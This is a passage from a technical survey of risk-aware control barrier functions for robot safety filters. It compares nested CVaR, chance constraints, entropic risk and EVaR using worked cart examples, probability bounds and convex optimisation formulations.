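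Perhaps more often, nested CVaR is more conservative than plain CVaR. If a cart slips 1 m with probability 10% in each of two independent steps, the plain CVaR of the total at β = 0.1 is −1.1, but the nested CVaR is −2, as if both slips were certain. Nested CVaR can raise a probability by a factor of up to 1/β at each step, and these factors multiply over time. At β = 0.05, it can therefore raise the probability of a ten-step path by a factor of up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. A nested CVaR can't be interpreted as the average over some fixed share of runs.

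Nested CVaR is used despite giving such an awkward number because it is time consistent. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015), following Andrzej Ruszczyński, defines time consistency roughly as the requirement that if two plans are the same until some later time, and one will then look riskier, it must also look riskier now. Plain CVaR fails this test on the tree above. Compare the cart's plan with an alternative that ends at exactly 0.9 m if the first step goes well and at 0.4 m if it does not. After the first step, the original plan has the higher CVaR in both cases, 1 against 0.9 if the step went well and 0.5 against 0.4 if it did not. Before the first step, the alternative has the higher plain CVaR, 0.4 against −0.165. A planner using plain CVaR would therefore choose the alternative, then rank the original higher after the first step,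 whatever the outcome. Nested CVaR ranks the original higher at both times.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) gives the general result that any time-consistent risk measure is a chain of one-step measures. This explains why *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, which uses the same framework as Singletary and colleagues, calls standard CVaR unsuitable for problems with many stages.

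Another way to avoid the regret is to assess the plan once at the start and then stick to it. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls this precommitted CVaR. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) points out that it resembles nested CVaR with a risk level that changes with what has happened so far. On the cart's tree, the plain CVaR of −0.165 averages the worst 1% of second steps after a good first step, and the worst 81% after a slide. A filter that follows such a plan must keep a record of the past, whereas the barrier condition needs only the present state.

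### The worst moment of a whole run

Even if the nested CVaR is good at each individual time, a run may still be likely to become unsafe at some point. Suppose a robot's score at each step is independently −1 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise. At β = 0.05 the CVaR of the next score is (0.01 × (−1) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 0.6, so the robot always meets the barrier condition with α = 0.6. Yet the score falls to −1 at least once within a hundred steps in 63% of runs.

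Chapman and colleagues apply CVaR to the worst moment of the run instead. In terms of scores, they look for the starting states from which some controller can keep

CVaR_β(min over t of h(x_t))

above a chosen threshold. For the dipping robot over a hundred steps this value is −1, since the worst 5% of runs all contain a dip. They argue that treating the run as one unit may be preferable in some applications, and for a robot that breaks at its first collision it clearly is. The difficulty is computational. Splitting this CVaR into single steps requires the history of the run, so the usual method of working backwards over states doesn't apply directly.

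They get round this with a bound that anyone can compute by ordinary dynamic programming. For any γ ≥ 1,

CVaR_β(min over t of h(x_t)) ≥ −(1/γ) log( (1/β) E[Σ_t exp(−γh(x_t))] ).

The derivation first replaces the minimum with a sum of exponentials, which introduces an error of at most log(T + 1)/γ over a horizon of T steps. It then uses Jensen's inequality to move CVaR inside the logarithm. Finally, the average of the largest fraction β of a positive quantity's values cannot exceed the quantity's overall mean divided by β. Since β appears only as a factor multiplying the expectation, the same calculation works for every risk level. The last step gives a loose bound when β is very small, though Chapman and colleagues show that the bound is tighter when the exponential sum has a fat tail.

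For costs that add up over time, a proposed less conservative variant of nested CVaR caps the reweighting in each of T steps at (1/β)^(1/T), so that the factors multiply to at most 1/β over the whole run. With β = 0.05 and ten steps, each step corresponds to a CVaR at level 0.74 instead of 0.05. The value always lies between plain CVaR and the mean, and a backward calculation on the original states gives a conservative estimate of it.

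### From risk values to probabilities

An engineer who has to certify a robot will usually want the probability that it stays safe. The CVaR condition gives one, because it implies the chance constraint at the same level: from a safe state, the robot leaves the safe set in the next step with probability at most β. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the chance of surviving each step, given survival so far, is at least 1 − β. Multiplying these gives

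P(safe for K steps) ≥ (1 − β)ᴷ.

| β | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.0005 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95.1% |

With a β of 0.1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for fifty steps is only about 0.5%. To be safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − ε, the designer needs β ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K), the formula that *DiffCVaR* also uses for its learned filter. A 95% guarantee over a hundred steps requires a β of about 0.0005. At ten steps a second, that covers only ten seconds, and a 95% guarantee for an hour requires a β of about one in 700,000.

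The cart from the previous section can satisfy the CVaR condition and still hit the wall in one step. Its wheels slip 0.2 m with probability 8% and 1 m with probability 2%, and again α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. At 0.4 m from the wall, the CVaR of its next score must be at least 0.2. The slips lower that CVaR by 0.52, so the cart has to back away by 0.32 m. Its next score is then 0.72 without a slip, 0.52 after a short slip and −0.28 after a long one. The CVaR is 0.2, which meets the condition, but the cart still hits the wall with probability 2%.

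The bound (1 − β)ᴷ is pessimistic about this cart over longer periods. Suppose the nominal controller always drives at the wall and the filter always has to intervene. Without slips, the cart settles 1.04 m from the wall, where even a long slip leaves it 4 cm clear. From there, the cart can collide only if a long slip comes within a few steps of an earlier slip. The bound doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if the cart were in the worst safe state at every step.

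A second bound is sometimes much tighter. CVaR is never above the mean, so a filter that meets the CVaR condition everywhere also meets the mean condition, for which Cosner and colleagues proved a guarantee. If h never exceeds M, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least (h(x₀)/M)αᴷ. For a robot that starts at the maximum score with α = 0.99, this gives 60.5% over fifty steps for any β, while the other bound gives 0.5% at β = 0.1. The theorem also limits the probability of deeper exits. With M = 1, the same robot has at most a 22% chance of falling below a score of −1 within those fifty steps. As before, the robot must move slowly to get these guarantees.

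### What CVaR adds to a probability condition

Mestres and colleagues get the same guarantee, (1 − β)ᴷ, from a chance constraint with δ = β, which never allows fewer commands than the CVaR condition. On this argument, someone who only wants to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set has no reason to use CVaR.

CVaR does limit how deep the violations go. If h never exceeds M, then for any depth d

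P(h⁺ ≤ −d) ≤ β(M − αh)/(M + d).

This holds because those outcomes all fall in the worst share β, and the other outcomes in that share are at most M, which limits how far they can raise the average. With M = 1 and β = 0.05, a cart at the boundary overshoots by 4 m or more with probability at most 1% per step. A 5% chance constraint would allow this with probability up to 5%. At 0.4 m from the wall, the chance constraint lets the cart with slipping wheels stay where it is. The cart then hits the wall with the same 2% probability as under CVaR but goes 60 cm past it instead of 28 cm.

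Direct probability conditions also give loose guarantees. Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor with δ = 0.1, using four versions of their condition that need only means, variances or samples. Over twenty steps, the theory guarantees a probability of at least 12% that a run is safe, but far fewer than 88% of the 400 runs per method were unsafe. The versions with fewer violations generally became impossible to satisfy at lower noise levels. On a real robot crossing a slippery sloped course, one version succeeded in four of five runs, while a filter that ignored the noise consistently failed.

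*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) continues this work with barriers built from flat pieces, which can describe complicated sets and are still practical to compute. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) applies the same chain of one-step probabilities to several robots at once.

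Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, object to all one-step conditions because small risks accumulate. They instead constrain the probability of staying safe over a long horizon. In their tests, each estimate of this probability used 10,000 sampled runs. In a simulation where each filter used the riskiest command it allowed, their method kept the probability near 90%. A CVaR barrier with β = 0.1 and α = 0.65 did better than two older barriers but did not keep the probability high.

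The objection is sound, as the dipping robot shows, but the simulation is odd evidence for it. The noise in one step had a standard deviation of about 0.63, so the CVaR at 10% is about 1.11 below the mean. The riskiest allowed commands should hold h around 3.2, almost four of its own standard deviations from the boundary, where exits within a hundred steps are rare. If the filter had averaged the worst 90% by mistake, it would have held h around 0.35 and failed often. A mix-up of conventions may explain the result, although the measure of safety may also differ.

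In the second simulation, the probability of being safe fell to zero under every barrier filter. The motors had no effect once h fell to 0.5, and the drift carried the robot out of the safe set. No command satisfies the CVaR condition in that region, so h was not a CVaR barrier function for the system and the theorem did not apply. The remedy is to redefine h so that the region lies outside the safe set.

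### Starting outside the safe set

If the robot starts at a negative score, the ordinary condition gives ρᵗ(h(x_t)) ≥ αᵗh(x₀), which rises towards zero without ever reaching it. Singletary and colleagues add a small positive target ε to get there in finite time:

ρ(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x) + ε(1 − α).

By translation invariance, this is the ordinary condition for the shifted score h − ε. The same induction therefore gives

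ρᵗ(h(x_t)) ≥ ε − αᵗ(ε − h(x₀)),

and the right-hand side reaches zero once

t ≥ log((ε − h(x₀))/ε) / log(1/α).

This t is a number of steps, rounded up to a whole number. In their cart-pole example, Singletary and colleagues use α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and h(x₀) = −0.2, and report the bound as 0.3667 seconds. The formula gives log 3/log 20 = 0.3667 steps, which rounds up to one step. With α = 0.05, the robot has to close 95% of the gap to ε in that step, so its next score must be worth at least 0.085. They report that the score became positive after 0.08 seconds, "well below the theoretical guarantee", but that agrees with the bound only if one simulation step lasted at least 0.08 seconds. An α of 0.8 would allow five steps.

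Reaching the set in this sense means that the nested risk value is no longer negative, but the robot itself may still be outside. The argument used for staying safe also gives a lower bound on the probability that the robot gets inside. With CVaR, each step makes at least the required progress with probability at least 1 − β, so at β = 0.05 the robot gets inside within five steps with probability at least 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

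A larger ε gives a faster return but requires more effort from the motors. Singletary and colleagues fix α and raise ε until the condition can no longer be met. ε also matters inside the safe set, where the risk value of the next score may fall towards ε but not below it.

### Several constraints and temporal logic

A robot usually has more than one thing to avoid, each with its own function hᵢ. To stay clear of all of them, Ahmadi and colleagues apply the condition to the smallest score:

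CVaR_β(minᵢ hᵢ(x⁺)) ≥ α minᵢ hᵢ(x).

The minimum then acts as a single barrier function, and the theorem applies to it unchanged. Each hᵢ is at least as large as the minimum, so by monotonicity the nested CVaR of each hᵢ is also non-negative.

Imposing a separate condition for each constraint is weaker than imposing one joint condition on the smallest margin. Suppose a cart is in the middle of a corridor 1.4 m wide. It slips 1 m to the left with probability 3% and 1 m to the right with probability 3%. At β = 0.05, the distance to either wall has a CVaR of (0.03 × (−0.3) + 0.02 × 0.7)/0.05 = 0.1, so with α = 0.1 the cart passes both separate tests. The smaller of the two distances is −0.3 in 6% of cases, so its CVaR is −0.3 and the cart fails the joint test. With k separate conditions, the one-step probability of breaking at least one constraint can be as high as kβ.

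For a robot that needs to satisfy only one of several constraints, such as staying in either of two rooms, the maximum of the hᵢ replaces the minimum, which protects the union of the sets. A non-negative nested CVaR for the maximum does not imply that any particular hᵢ has one, although Ahmadi and colleagues infer that at least one does. Suppose the robot ends up in each room with probability one half, and each room's score is 1 when the robot is in it and −1 otherwise. The larger score is always 1 because the robot is always in one of the rooms, but each room's own score has a CVaR of −1 at any β up to one half.

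Minima and maxima are not enough to specify tasks with deadlines. In *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020) add risk measures to a temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "always avoid the obstacles and reach the goal within six seconds". The randomness comes from uncertain obstacle and goal positions. Basic statements in the language limit the risk of violating one constraint at one moment, and "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these statements over time. The language can therefore require that the risk of hitting an obstacle stays low at every moment, but it cannot limit the risk of a collision over the whole run. They chose this restriction to make the problem tractable.

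In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, two paths pass between uncertain obstacles, and one ends nearer the centre of the goal. That path scores higher under both chance constraints and CVaR when the obstacle positions are fairly certain. When they double the variance of the positions, it still scores higher under chance constraints, but the other path scores higher under CVaR over the worst 20% of cases, because avoiding the obstacles now counts for more. To find commands, they replace each risk statement with an ordinary constraint on h at the mean positions, plus a safety margin. If h is linear in the robot's position, the right margin makes the replacement exact, and a deterministic barrier function can then enforce the constraint.

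## Using entropic risk or entropic value-at-risk instead

With entropic risk in place of CVaR, the barrier condition becomes

ρ_θ(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x), where ρ_θ(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)].

Entropic risk is not coherent, so the safety theorem of Singletary and colleagues does not cover it, but a slightly different proof works. Unlike the CVaR condition, the entropic condition gives a bound on the exit probability that tightens with distance from the boundary. It also applies to the score at time t itself, whereas the CVaR condition applies to a nested value.

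### The proof without positive homogeneity

The CVaR proof uses positive homogeneity to replace ρ(αh(x₁)) with αρ(h(x₁)). The induction needs only an inequality, ρ(αX) ≥ αρ(X). Entropic risk satisfies it because it is concave (the mixture axiom) and assigns the value zero to a certain score of zero. Mixing X with the constant 0 in the proportions α and 1 − α gives

ρ_θ(αX) ≥ αρ_θ(X) + (1 − α)ρ_θ(0) = αρ_θ(X).

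Together with monotonicity, this gives the two-step result

ρ_θ(ρ_θ(h(x₂))) ≥ ρ_θ(αh(x₁)) ≥ αρ_θ(h(x₁)) ≥ α²h(x₀),

and further steps work the same way. The middle inequality usually has some slack. The formula for entropic risk implies ρ_θ(αX) = αρ_{αθ}(X), so shrinking the score by α has the same effect as lowering θ to αθ. As Guth and Kunisch (2025), in *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control*, note, entropic risk becomes strictly more cautious as θ grows unless the quantity is constant.

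The proof also covers decay functions such as a(h) = max(h/2, h − 1). It uses Jensen's inequality as it does for coherent measures, but entropic risk adds a penalty to each mean. A convex a that stays below h for positive h never has a slope above 1, so moving the penalty inside a cannot increase the total. Therefore, ρ_θ(a(X)) ≥ a(ρ_θ(X)).

### An exit bound that improves with distance

Whenever h(x⁺) ≤ 0, the quantity exp(−θh(x⁺)) is at least 1, and it is positive in every other case. Its mean is therefore at least the probability of an exit:

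P(h(x⁺) ≤ 0) ≤ E[exp(−θh(x⁺))] = exp(−θρ_θ(h(x⁺))) ≤ exp(−θαh(x)).

This is the Chernoff bound that also underlies EVaR. Unless h has a known maximum, the CVaR condition guarantees only β, wherever the robot is in the safe set. For the cart with α = 0.5, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Entropic risk, θ = 6 per metre | CVaR, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 55% | 5% |
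| 0.5 m | 22% | 5% |
| 1 m | 5% | 5% |
| 2 m | 0.25% | 5% |
| 4 m | 0.0006% | 5% |

The cart's wheels slip 0.2 m with probability 8% and 1 m with probability 2%. When the cart is 2 m from the wall, the entropic filter allows a step of 0.63 m and the CVaR filter allows 0.48 m. The entropic filter also gives the better guarantee at that distance. Within a metre of the wall, CVaR gives the better guarantee, and at the wall the entropic bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

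A better bound does not necessarily mean a safer filter. If the next score is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the entropic condition is

μ − θσ²/2 ≥ αh.

With σ = 0.3 m, θ = 10 per metre and the cart again 2 m from the wall, the entropic filter keeps μ at 1.45 m or more. At that limit, the cart exits with a probability of about one in 1.5 million, while the exponential bound is one in 22,000. The CVaR filter at 5% keeps μ at 1.62 m or more. At its limit, the exit probability is about one in 29 million, although the filter guarantees only one in 20. A designer who trusts the Gaussian model can compute these probabilities directly. The exponential bound is useful when the shape of the distribution is unclear but the designer can bound its exponential moment.

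Under the Gaussian formula, the entropic margin is proportional to the variance and the CVaR margin to the standard deviation. Doubling σ to 0.6 m therefore quadruples the entropic margin, from 0.45 m to 1.8 m, but only doubles the CVaR margin, from 0.62 m to 1.24 m. *SafeMind* (2026), a control framework for four-legged robots, has a barrier with a "risk-sensitivity parameter" that multiplies the standard deviation, whereas θ multiplies the variance, so its margin grows as it would under Gaussian CVaR.

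### What the condition implies about later steps

Nested CVaR is hard to interpret because it differs from the CVaR of the final score. Entropic risk does not have this problem. The inner layer takes a logarithm, the outer layer immediately undoes it with an exponential, and what remains is an expectation of a conditional expectation:

ρ_θ(ρ_θ(h(x₂))) = −(1/θ) log E[E[exp(−θh(x₂)) | x₁]] = ρ_θ(h(x₂)).

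The cart on two patches of floor, which had a nested CVaR of 0.5 and a plain CVaR of −0.165, illustrates this. With θ = 1 per metre, the second step has a value of 1.09 m if the cart stayed at 2 m and 0.5 m if it slid to 1 m. These values have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and their entropic risk is 1.05 m. Applying the formula once to the three possible final positions gives the same result. The path meets the barrier condition at every step with θ = 1. With θ = 2 it does not, because if the cart is at 2 m before the second step, the possible 5 m slip lowers the step's value to −0.70 m, and the condition requires at least 1 m.

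After t steps the theorem therefore reads ρ_θ(h(x_t)) ≥ αᵗh(x₀), with a single layer of risk. The Chernoff bound then applies to any depth d at time t:

P(h(x_t) ≤ −d) ≤ exp(−θ(αᵗh(x₀) + d)).

The bound can be loose. On the two patches, it gives an exit probability of up to 35% even with the exact value of 1.05 m, while the real probability is 0.95%. For d = 0, the bound also rises towards 100% as t grows, because αᵗh(x₀) shrinks to zero.

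A positive target ε, like the one that brings a robot back from outside the safe set, prevents this. The condition is then ρ_θ(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x) + (1 − α)ε. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* multiplies one-step bounds, each of which assumes only that the robot was still in the safe set one step earlier. In the notation used here, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

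(1 − exp(−θ(αh(x₀) + (1 − α)ε))) (1 − exp(−θ(1 − α)ε))ᴷ⁻¹.

The single-layer result allows a stronger bound. By translation invariance, the shifted score h − ε meets the ordinary condition, so a robot that starts with h(x₀) ≥ ε has ρ_θ(h(x_t)) ≥ ε at every later step. (The condition must hold outside the safe set too.) Each step then has an exit probability of at most exp(−θε), and adding these up gives

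P(exit within K steps) ≤ K exp(−θε).

With θ = 6 per metre, a 95% guarantee over a hundred steps requires an ε of 1.27 m for any α. Under the product formula, the same guarantee requires an ε of about 2.5 m when α = 0.5 and 12.6 m when α = 0.9.

### What entropic risk costs

These results are of no use with heavy-tailed noise, for which entropic risk is minus infinity, whereas CVaR needs only a finite mean.

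A designer also has to choose θ to suit the units of h and cannot read it as a probability. The designer can use the exit bound to set θ indirectly, by choosing a distance h and an acceptable one-step exit probability p and taking θ = log(1/p)/(αh). With p = 5%, h = 1 m and α = 0.5, this gives the θ of about 6 per metre used above.

### Filters that use entropic risk

*Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version of the condition. Its score is a threshold minus a learned estimate of future safety costs. From every state in the safe set, the entropic risk of the next score must be at least a fixed margin m, which limits the probability of leaving the set to exp(−θm) per step.

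*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters* added the decay factor and extended the method to several robots that have access to each other's states but not each other's commands. Each robot looks for a command that would meet the condition even if all the others chose the worst possible commands. If at least one robot finds and uses such a command, the whole team meets the condition. A robot that finds none stays close to a policy already known to be safe.

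In one simulation, two robots pulled a mass on springs towards a target near a position limit. The nominal controller overshot the limit, while the filter slowed the robots and mostly kept them within the limit. In another, two to four robots had to avoid each other, and the number of violations fell as θ rose. Tracking error hardly changed with two or three robots but grew with four.

The theory explains little of this success. The tests used ε = 0, for which the product formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step. In the spring example, with α = 0.1, θ = 1 and a maximum score of 5, even the first-step bound allows an exit probability of 61%. The filter also estimated each expectation from five samples, so a large θ made it plan for the worst of the five. That sample may be far from the worst case, because five samples miss the worst 5% of outcomes 77% of the time.

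This appears to be the only new barrier filter of 2025 or 2026 that uses entropic risk. CVaR is much more common. It appears in *DiffCVaR* and *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*. It is also the worked example in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses both VaR and CVaR.

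Few barrier functions use entropic risk, but it has a long history in optimal control. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) connects it exactly to worst-case control for certain systems that are affine in the disturbance. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use an exponential criterion, without a barrier function, to keep a learning agent in a safe set in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*.

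### A barrier condition with EVaR

A designer who prefers to set β can use EVaR, which optimizes over θ instead of fixing it. The barrier condition is then EVaR_β(h(x⁺)) ≥ αh(x).

EVaR is coherent, so the theorem of Singletary and colleagues applies to it directly. Because EVaR is never above CVaR, a filter that meets this condition also has every guarantee of the CVaR filter at the same β. If the search ends at a finite value θ*, the Chernoff bound adds an exponential factor:

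P(h(x⁺) ≤ 0) ≤ β exp(−θ*αh(x)).

For the cart with slipping wheels, θ* is about 5.9 per metre at β = 0.05. At 0.2 m from the wall the bound is 2.8%, close to the actual 2% for a cart that takes the largest allowed step, and at 2 m it is 0.014%. However, as found earlier, the largest allowed step from 2 m is only 13 cm, compared with 48 cm under CVaR. The single-layer result also no longer holds, since θ* can change from step to step.

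*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) notes another difference: EVaR is strictly monotone, whereas CVaR is only monotone. If every step without a slip carried the cart an extra metre away from the wall, the CVaR of the disturbance would stay at −0.52, because the worst 5% of outcomes would be the same, but EVaR would rise from −0.87 to −0.81. Akella and colleagues list EVaR among the tail risk measures, which they define as depending only on the tail, although EVaR generally depends on the other outcomes too. EVaR is not strictly monotone when the worst outcome has a probability of β or more, because EVaR and CVaR then both equal that outcome, whatever the other outcomes are.

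Computing EVaR over a finite list of outcomes involves a limit on the relative entropy between the new probabilities qⱼ and the original pⱼ. This limit can be split into one constraint per outcome, qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) ≤ δⱼ, where the δⱼ add up to at most −log β. Each constraint describes an exponential cone, a convex set that some commercial solvers handle directly, whereas CVaR needs only linear constraints.

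### EVaR in motion planning

Nobody seems to have published a barrier filter that uses EVaR. The closest evidence comes from the receding-horizon planners of Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, which plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. These planners limit the risk of entering an obstacle at each planned step. They do not filter a nominal command or use a decay factor to link the next score to the present one.

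In 2020, Dixit and colleagues compared EVaR with CVaR on a simulated two-dimensional system. A single obstacle had a 75% chance of being in one place and a 25% chance of being in another. The planner had to keep the risk value of the depth inside the obstacle at or below 0.04. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended in a collision. The last two columns, calculated from the definitions, show how much probability each measure can shift to the less likely position.

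| β | Collisions, EVaR | Collisions, CVaR | Rarer position, EVaR | Rarer position, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 97% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 17% | 81% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 14% | 65% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 74% | 46% | 28% |

The EVaR planner had fewer collisions at every level, but the risk measure cannot explain the whole gap. At β = 0.1 both measures equal the worst outcome, so the two planners had the same constraint, yet the EVaR planner had no collisions and the other had seven. The solvers may have converged to different local optima or used the 0.04 allowance differently. At β = 0.3 the constraints are also nearly the same, but the gap is 17 percentage points.

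The counts suggest that the code did not use the mistaken entropy limit printed in this paper. With that limit, the EVaR planner would have been most cautious in the bottom row, where 66 runs collided.

In 2022, Dixit and colleagues extended the planner to noisy dynamics and any coherent risk measure, and counted how often the planning problem had no solution. Across 50 runs per level, this happened in 6.4% of CVaR problems and 0.18% of EVaR problems at β = 0.2, and in 2.7% of CVaR problems and no EVaR problems at β = 0.1. EVaR is the stricter measure, but it failed less often, probably because its plans kept the robot farther from the obstacle, which left more room for the next plan. A barrier filter looks only one step ahead, so it might not benefit in the same way.

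The EVaR planner took 42 seconds per planning step on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for the CVaR planner. Both planned eight steps ahead and used binary variables for the sides of the obstacle, but they used different solvers. A one-step EVaR barrier would be a much smaller problem. For a given command and a short list of disturbances, checking the condition requires only a search over θ.

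## Turning the condition into a problem solved at every step

The shape of the set of allowed commands mostly determines whether a filter can solve its problem quickly and reliably enough to run many times a second.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In a convex set, exactly one command is nearest to the nominal one, and a solver has found it when small changes no longer improve its answer. If the set is empty, a good solver can prove it. Without convexity, the solver may stop at a safe command that is farther from the nominal one than necessary, or fail to find a command when one exists.

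### Two bad scenarios

Let the command have two components, u₁ and u₂, and let Z = h⁺ − αh be the margin by which the next score meets the requirement. With probability 90%, Z is 10 whatever the command. There are also two bad scenarios, each with probability 5%. Z equals u₁ in the first and u₂ in the second.

| β | Commands allowed by the chance constraint | Commands allowed by CVaR |
|---|---|---|
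| 0.05 | u₁ ≥ 0 or u₂ ≥ 0 | u₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≥ 0 |
| 0.1 | all | roughly u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0 |

At β = 0.05 the chance constraint allows one scenario to fail but not both, so the allowed set is the union of two half-planes. This set is not convex, because it contains (−3, 1) and (1, −3) but not their midpoint (−1, −1), which fails in both scenarios. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of the worse scenario, so the CVaR is the smaller of u₁ and u₂, and the set allowed by the CVaR constraint is a convex quadrant.

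At β = 0.1, the chance constraint lets both scenarios fail, so it allows every command, including (−1000, −1000). The CVaR is now the average of u₁ and u₂, as long as neither exceeds 10. A scenario above 10 is no longer among the worst 10%, so increasing its value further can't offset more of the other's shortfall. The exact set is the part of the half-plane u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0 where both components are at least −10, and it is still convex.

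CVaR is also stricter. If the nominal command is (−2, −1), the chance constraint at β = 0.05 changes it to (−2, 0), a distance of 1, while CVaR changes it to (0, 0), a distance of 2.24. In return, the CVaR filter behaves more smoothly, because with a fixed convex set the output never moves farther than the input. Under the chance constraint, a nominal command of (−1, −0.99) becomes (−1, 0), but (−0.99, −1) becomes (0, −1). A change of about 0.01 in the input moves the output by 1.4, which could make a robot switch back and forth between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

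With more scenarios, the chance constraint becomes a combinatorial problem. Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios and β = 0.05. A command is allowed if it is safe in at least 95 of them, and there are about 75 million ways to choose the other five. The usual approach gives each scenario a yes-or-no variable, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Akella and colleagues say such programs take much more computation to solve, and recommend CVaR and EVaR as convex substitutes. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* also uses yes-or-no variables in its filter. Its problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program if the model and the command limits are both linear in the command. Otherwise it is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which may be too slow for real-time use, especially on embedded hardware.

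*Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) justifies CVaR by describing the paper's chance constraint as non-convex and computationally intractable. Not all chance constraints are. If the next score is Gaussian with a mean that is linear in the command and a fixed spread, a chance constraint with β below one half is a single linear inequality, like the CVaR constraint but with a smaller margin.

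### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR over 100 scenarios looks just as combinatorial at first. The average of the worst five must be at least αh, which means that every group of five must have an average of at least αh, and there are again 75 million groups. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids listing them:

CVaR_β(X) = max over ζ of { ζ − (1/β) E[(ζ − X)₊] },

where (y)₊ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The number ζ is a trial threshold. The formula takes the average shortfall below the threshold, divides it by β and subtracts the result from ζ.

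To see why it works, start with the fact that X is never below ζ − (ζ − X)₊. Average both sides over the worst share β of outcomes. The left side becomes the CVaR. The right side becomes ζ minus 1/β times the part of E[(ζ − X)₊] that those outcomes contribute, and this part cannot exceed the whole expectation. So every ζ gives a lower bound:

CVaR_β(X) ≥ ζ − (1/β) E[(ζ − X)₊].

The bound is exact when ζ is the VaR. Every outcome in the worst share is then at or below ζ, so X equals ζ − (ζ − X)₊ for each, and the other outcomes have no shortfall. An outcome exactly at the VaR also has zero shortfall, so the bound doesn't depend on how much of that outcome's probability belongs to the worst share. The formula is therefore correct for lumpy distributions, where the popular shortcut fails.

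We can check this with the cart that slips 0.2 m with 8% probability and 1 m with 2% probability. At β = 0.05, a threshold of 0 gives −0.72, −0.2 gives −0.52, −0.5 gives −0.70 and −1 gives −1. The largest value, −0.52, occurs at the VaR of −0.2 and matches the CVaR found earlier.

Now let hⱼ(u) be the next score in scenario j, which has probability pⱼ. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, ζ and s₁, …, s_N, subject to

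ζ − (1/β) Σ pⱼsⱼ ≥ αh(x),

sⱼ ≥ ζ − hⱼ(u) and sⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

Each slack variable sⱼ represents the shortfall in one scenario. The solver can use any ζ for which the expression in the formula reaches αh(x), because the constraint requires only that the maximum over ζ be at least that large. Slacks larger than the true shortfalls only lower the left side, so the constraint still guarantees the CVaR condition.

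For the cart 2 m from the wall with α = 0.5, the solution is u = 0.48. The three possible next scores are 1.52, 1.32 and 0.52. The threshold is 1.32, and only the long slip falls below it, by 0.8. The left side is then 1.32 − 20 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 1, which equals the required score.

With 100 scenarios and a two-dimensional command, the program has 103 variables and 201 inequalities, not counting the motor limits. If every hⱼ is linear in u, all the inequalities are linear and this is a quadratic program. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) obtains a convex quadratic program for its vehicle filter in this way. Choosing the number of scenarios is a separate problem of estimating the risk from samples.

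The same program can handle several safety constraints. The joint condition on the smallest score needs no extra slacks, only the inequality sⱼ ≥ ζ − hᵢⱼ(u) for every constraint i and scenario j. Separate conditions need one threshold per constraint and one slack for each pair of constraint and scenario, so 20 obstacles with 100 samples each require 2,000 slacks. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a version with separate thresholds but slacks shared by all the obstacles in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because one obstacle's shortfall also enters the conditions for all the others.

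### When the allowed set is convex

As in the noise-free case, the allowed set is convex if the next score is concave in the command, but now this must hold in every scenario. If u and v are two allowed commands, concavity gives

h⁺(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≥ λh⁺(u) + (1 − λ)h⁺(v)

whatever the disturbance. Monotonicity and the mixture axiom then show that the CVaR of the left side is at least λ times the CVaR for u plus 1 − λ times the CVaR for v. Both of these are at least αh(x), so the mixed command is allowed too. The argument works for any measure with those two properties, which includes EVaR and entropic risk. VaR has only the first, and the two half-planes show what goes wrong without the second.

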